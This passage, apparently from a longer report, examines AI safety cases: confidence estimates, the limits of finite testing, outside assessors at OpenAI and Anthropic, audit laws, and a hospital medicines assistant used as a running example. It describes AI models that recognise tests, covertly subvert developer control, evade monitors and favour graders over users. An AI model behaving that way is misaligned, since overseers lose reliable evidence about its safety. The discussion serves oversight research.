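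In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center examined 12 published methods and found similar problems. Some of the methods used networks of conditional probabilities, and others used Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Graydon and Holloway changed the proponents' own examples, recalculated the results, and found that the methods could produce implausible answers. The proponents had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible result, rather than with an experiment or a comparison with past cases.

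In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried to find a better way to assess confidence in the argument that a model can't help hackers. They used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. Language models played all the experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues still found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but they thought the attempt improved the case.

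That seems the best use of the method, because the models on the panel may make the same mistakes, as a model and its automated grader can.

Practitioners also seem cautious about such numbers. The 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* relied mostly on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about quantitative methods. The hospital could do the same for most of its case and give numbers only where it can count something, such as how many planted errors its pharmacists catch. For the top claim, a director would learn more from a list of the weakest assumptions than from a single percentage.

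### Open-ended systems and finite tests

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that nobody can calculate this rate for a capable general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. No finite set of tests can therefore provide comprehensive assurance of its safety. If so, a safety case for such a system can't fully support its main claim, however well its writers organise the evidence.

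Navaie replies by comparing AI safety research to clinical research. A drug trial can't include every kind of patient or combination of illnesses, but rules for collecting and reporting evidence still make claims about drugs more reliable and easier to challenge. Navaie proposes eight such principles for AI safety research. They are meant to make claims checkable, and Navaie says explicitly that following them would not certify any system as safe. The required evidence should also become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse, so the hospital could demand more evidence about insulin than about vitamins.

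The comparison with medicine is helpful, but it makes AI testing look more reliable than it is. The tablets in a trial are chemically the same as those sold later, whereas a vendor can replace a model between the test and the launch. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

The objection is most convincing against claims that a system is safe for any use. The hospital makes a narrower claim, and it can estimate how often its assistant fails in ordinary use from a random sample of conversations, without listing every possible question. Sampling doesn't account for patients who deliberately look for a weakness, or for events that have never happened before. A frontier developer can't narrow its claim in the same way without restricting how its product can be used, so its case has to depend more on containing the model, noticing trouble and stopping it in time.

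### Gathering evidence before making the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report his view, think he has identified a real problem in how AI developers use safety cases. Safety engineers call a case that only gives official approval to a decision "paper safety". But Feakins and colleagues reply that in safety engineering, a safety case is meant to bring together evidence about risks throughout development, so a properly run case would do what Greenblatt wants.

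The reply is a fair description of good practice, but Nimrod shows that established industries don't always follow it. Greenblatt's alternative has a problem too, because someone still has to interpret the evidence. If three patients in a trial misread their instructions, someone has to argue whether this is acceptable. Without a written argument, that person's reasoning is harder to criticise.

Setting the criteria before seeing the results matters more than what the document is called. Before its trial, the hospital could write down which results would make it reject the assistant, and have someone outside the project keep a dated copy. For example, it might commit to stopping if fewer than 90% of patients can explain their doses correctly. If the result is 84%, the project team can still argue for going ahead, but readers can see that it has changed its standard.

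### When the developer judges itself

A developer that writes its own case usually chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and decides which doubts to dismiss. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in November 2025, when it described outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

Independent checks seem to be uncommon in AI safety research. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or outside red-teaming of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did the coding alone, so the finding needs an independent check. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

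*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for outside reviewers to assess an AI system. The paper uses "audit" to mean a review that looks mainly at results after deployment to find what is wrong. In its own process, reviewers also examine how people built the system and suggest improvements along the way. They first identify who was responsible for what at each stage, from leaders and developers to users and the people affected. They then interview these people, rate the system against a table of good practices, and write a report with recommendations.

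Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that labels business documents for a large company and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, and the process found problems specific to each system. But the researchers applied their own method and did not test whether a better process leads to less harm. For the hospital, their main contribution is the interviews. A reviewer who talks to the night staff may learn that nobody reads the pharmacist queue after midnight, which no document would reveal.

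### OpenAI's outside assessors

The largest recent experiment with outside review is at the AI companies themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should work inside the company with the access of an employee. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those arose much earlier. They also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model.

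On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
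| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

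Apollo Research's part is closest to the review of a safety case. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation proposes that assessors should try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the ways in which its developer aligns or controls it. thezvi quotes the version in the agreement with OpenAI, which in substance is:

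1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. The third is only as strong as the fourth, because a clean record is weaker evidence if monitors miss attempts, just as it is if graders miss dangerous answers. Models may also recognise the tests, which would weaken the second claim.

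There is already some reason to doubt the first claim. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. This suggests that training can teach a model aims its developer didn't intend, although it isn't subversion. Six people from Apollo Research will have four months to investigate all this.

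### How independent the assessors are

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier training runs and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the staff and can request redactions of non-public information.

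Critics think these terms give the company too much control. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting problems.

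Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but anyone can check his point about access against Transluce's published terms.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the investigation of the Hugging Face incident was already short of time and staff. The outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators described these limits themselves.

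OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Critics might reasonably credit OpenAI for two terms: Transluce is taking no payment, and both Transluce and Apollo Research may tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

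Anthropic has offered METR broader access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. The terms differ from Transluce's in several ways:

| | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, tests and records | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Talking to employees | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | Anthropic encourages employees to share information |
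| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but can't include results on internal-only models | Anthropic has given up the right to block it |
| Redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design |

The third row matters most to a reader of a safety case. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, and a rule against publishing results on internal models could hide evidence about that stage of development. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to management, but outsiders won't see them.

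Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It reserves the broadest access for METR, and assessors at the lowest of its three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its commercial partner, and that Anthropic pays for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic is legally free to ask its evaluators to leave.

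Outside review can find problems even under restrictive terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several weaknesses, though they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Such findings are enough to justify outside review, but having been reviewed doesn't show that a developer is safe. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser can fail as badly as the company it advises.

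The hospital needs a much smaller review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls one kind "confirmation", in which an assessor checks how a developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A pharmacist from another hospital could do this by marking the vendor's answers again. Marking a random 100 of the 1,000 would not be enough, because the sample could contain no dangerous answers even if the full set had as many as 28. Marking all 1,000 would take 50 hours. The hospital should pay for those hours whatever the pharmacist finds, and agree in advance that its board will see the report unedited.

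### What the law requires

Most of the AI companies' arrangements are voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its assessments as support for its commitments under the accord it and other companies signed at the White House in September, but the accord leaves companies considerable control over what outsiders see.

A law could give assessors rights that a company can't withdraw. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's AI Act lets makers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices.

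New York City's experience shows that an audit law can achieve little. Since 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the results at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to their own tool, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a report were breaking the law.

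An audit requirement for AI safety could fail in the same way if developers decided which models it covers. It would also achieve little if auditors could examine only the documents a developer chose to provide. Even a well-drafted law can't create enough qualified auditors, and the Hugging Face example suggests they would need far more than six days.

### Keeping a case up to date

A case that is accurate when its writers finish it can be misleading a month later. In 2008 Tim Kelly, who developed much of the notation for safety cases, criticised "shelf-ware", cases that an organisation files away after approval.

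One remedy is to decide in advance which events reopen the case. The hospital's list might begin like this:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, filter or database | Every claim based on tests of the old version | Keep the old version until the new one passes the 400 interaction cases and a fresh test for wrong doses |
| A drug agency publishes a new warning | The list of interactions | Add the drug to the list and send questions about it to a pharmacist until the assistant passes the new tests |
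| Pharmacists miss too many planted errors | The claim about wrong doses | Pause the service until the hospital has fixed the review |
| A patient comes to serious harm | The claim that should have prevented it | Pause the service or the topic, and investigate |

The hospital has to choose how many missed planted errors should trigger a pause in the service. Its limit holds only while pharmacists catch more than 83% of dangerous answers. Suppose it plants 60 errors in each check and pauses the service if pharmacists miss seven or more. If they are really catching 95%, the check has about a 3% chance of raising a false alarm. If their catch rate has fallen to 83%, the check has about a 90% chance of detecting the fall. A stricter threshold would catch smaller declines but interrupt the service more often.

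Some changes, such as patients slowly becoming more trusting, have no obvious trigger, so the hospital also needs reviews on fixed dates. METR likewise designed the assessments in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a public release. They cover each company's most capable internal models and how the company uses and monitors AI.

Software can do some of the updating. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a safety case that changes along with the system. Each piece of evidence becomes a record in a fixed format that lists the property tested, how it was measured, the result, the conditions, and where to find the test log. The record also contains a code computed from the tested file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, so the old result can't be applied to the new version without anyone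 noticing.

The software then combines the records and compares them with a written policy. One of Zhao's example policies requires a document-search system to find relevant documents more than 90% of the time and to score above 95% for resisting attempts to break its rules. If a component falls short, the software blocks the new version before release. Zhao built a prototype and applied it to a system of this kind, where it blocked versions that broke the policy. The mechanism worked in this trial, but if the policy set the wrong limits, the software would let an unsafe system through.

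Rules for combining records also need care. In another example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, to be cautious. The same rule could overstate the reliability of a medicines assistant that needs both a correct database entry and a correct reading of it. If those steps succeed 80% and 60% of the time, both might succeed as little as 40% of the time, because the failures may fall on different questions.

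The hospital couldn't run this system alone, since only the vendor has the model's files. It could ask the vendor for a new code with every release and switch the assistant off if the code changes without notice. A person would still have to read the incident reports, because a patient who took the wrong dose at home would not appear in the vendor's test log.
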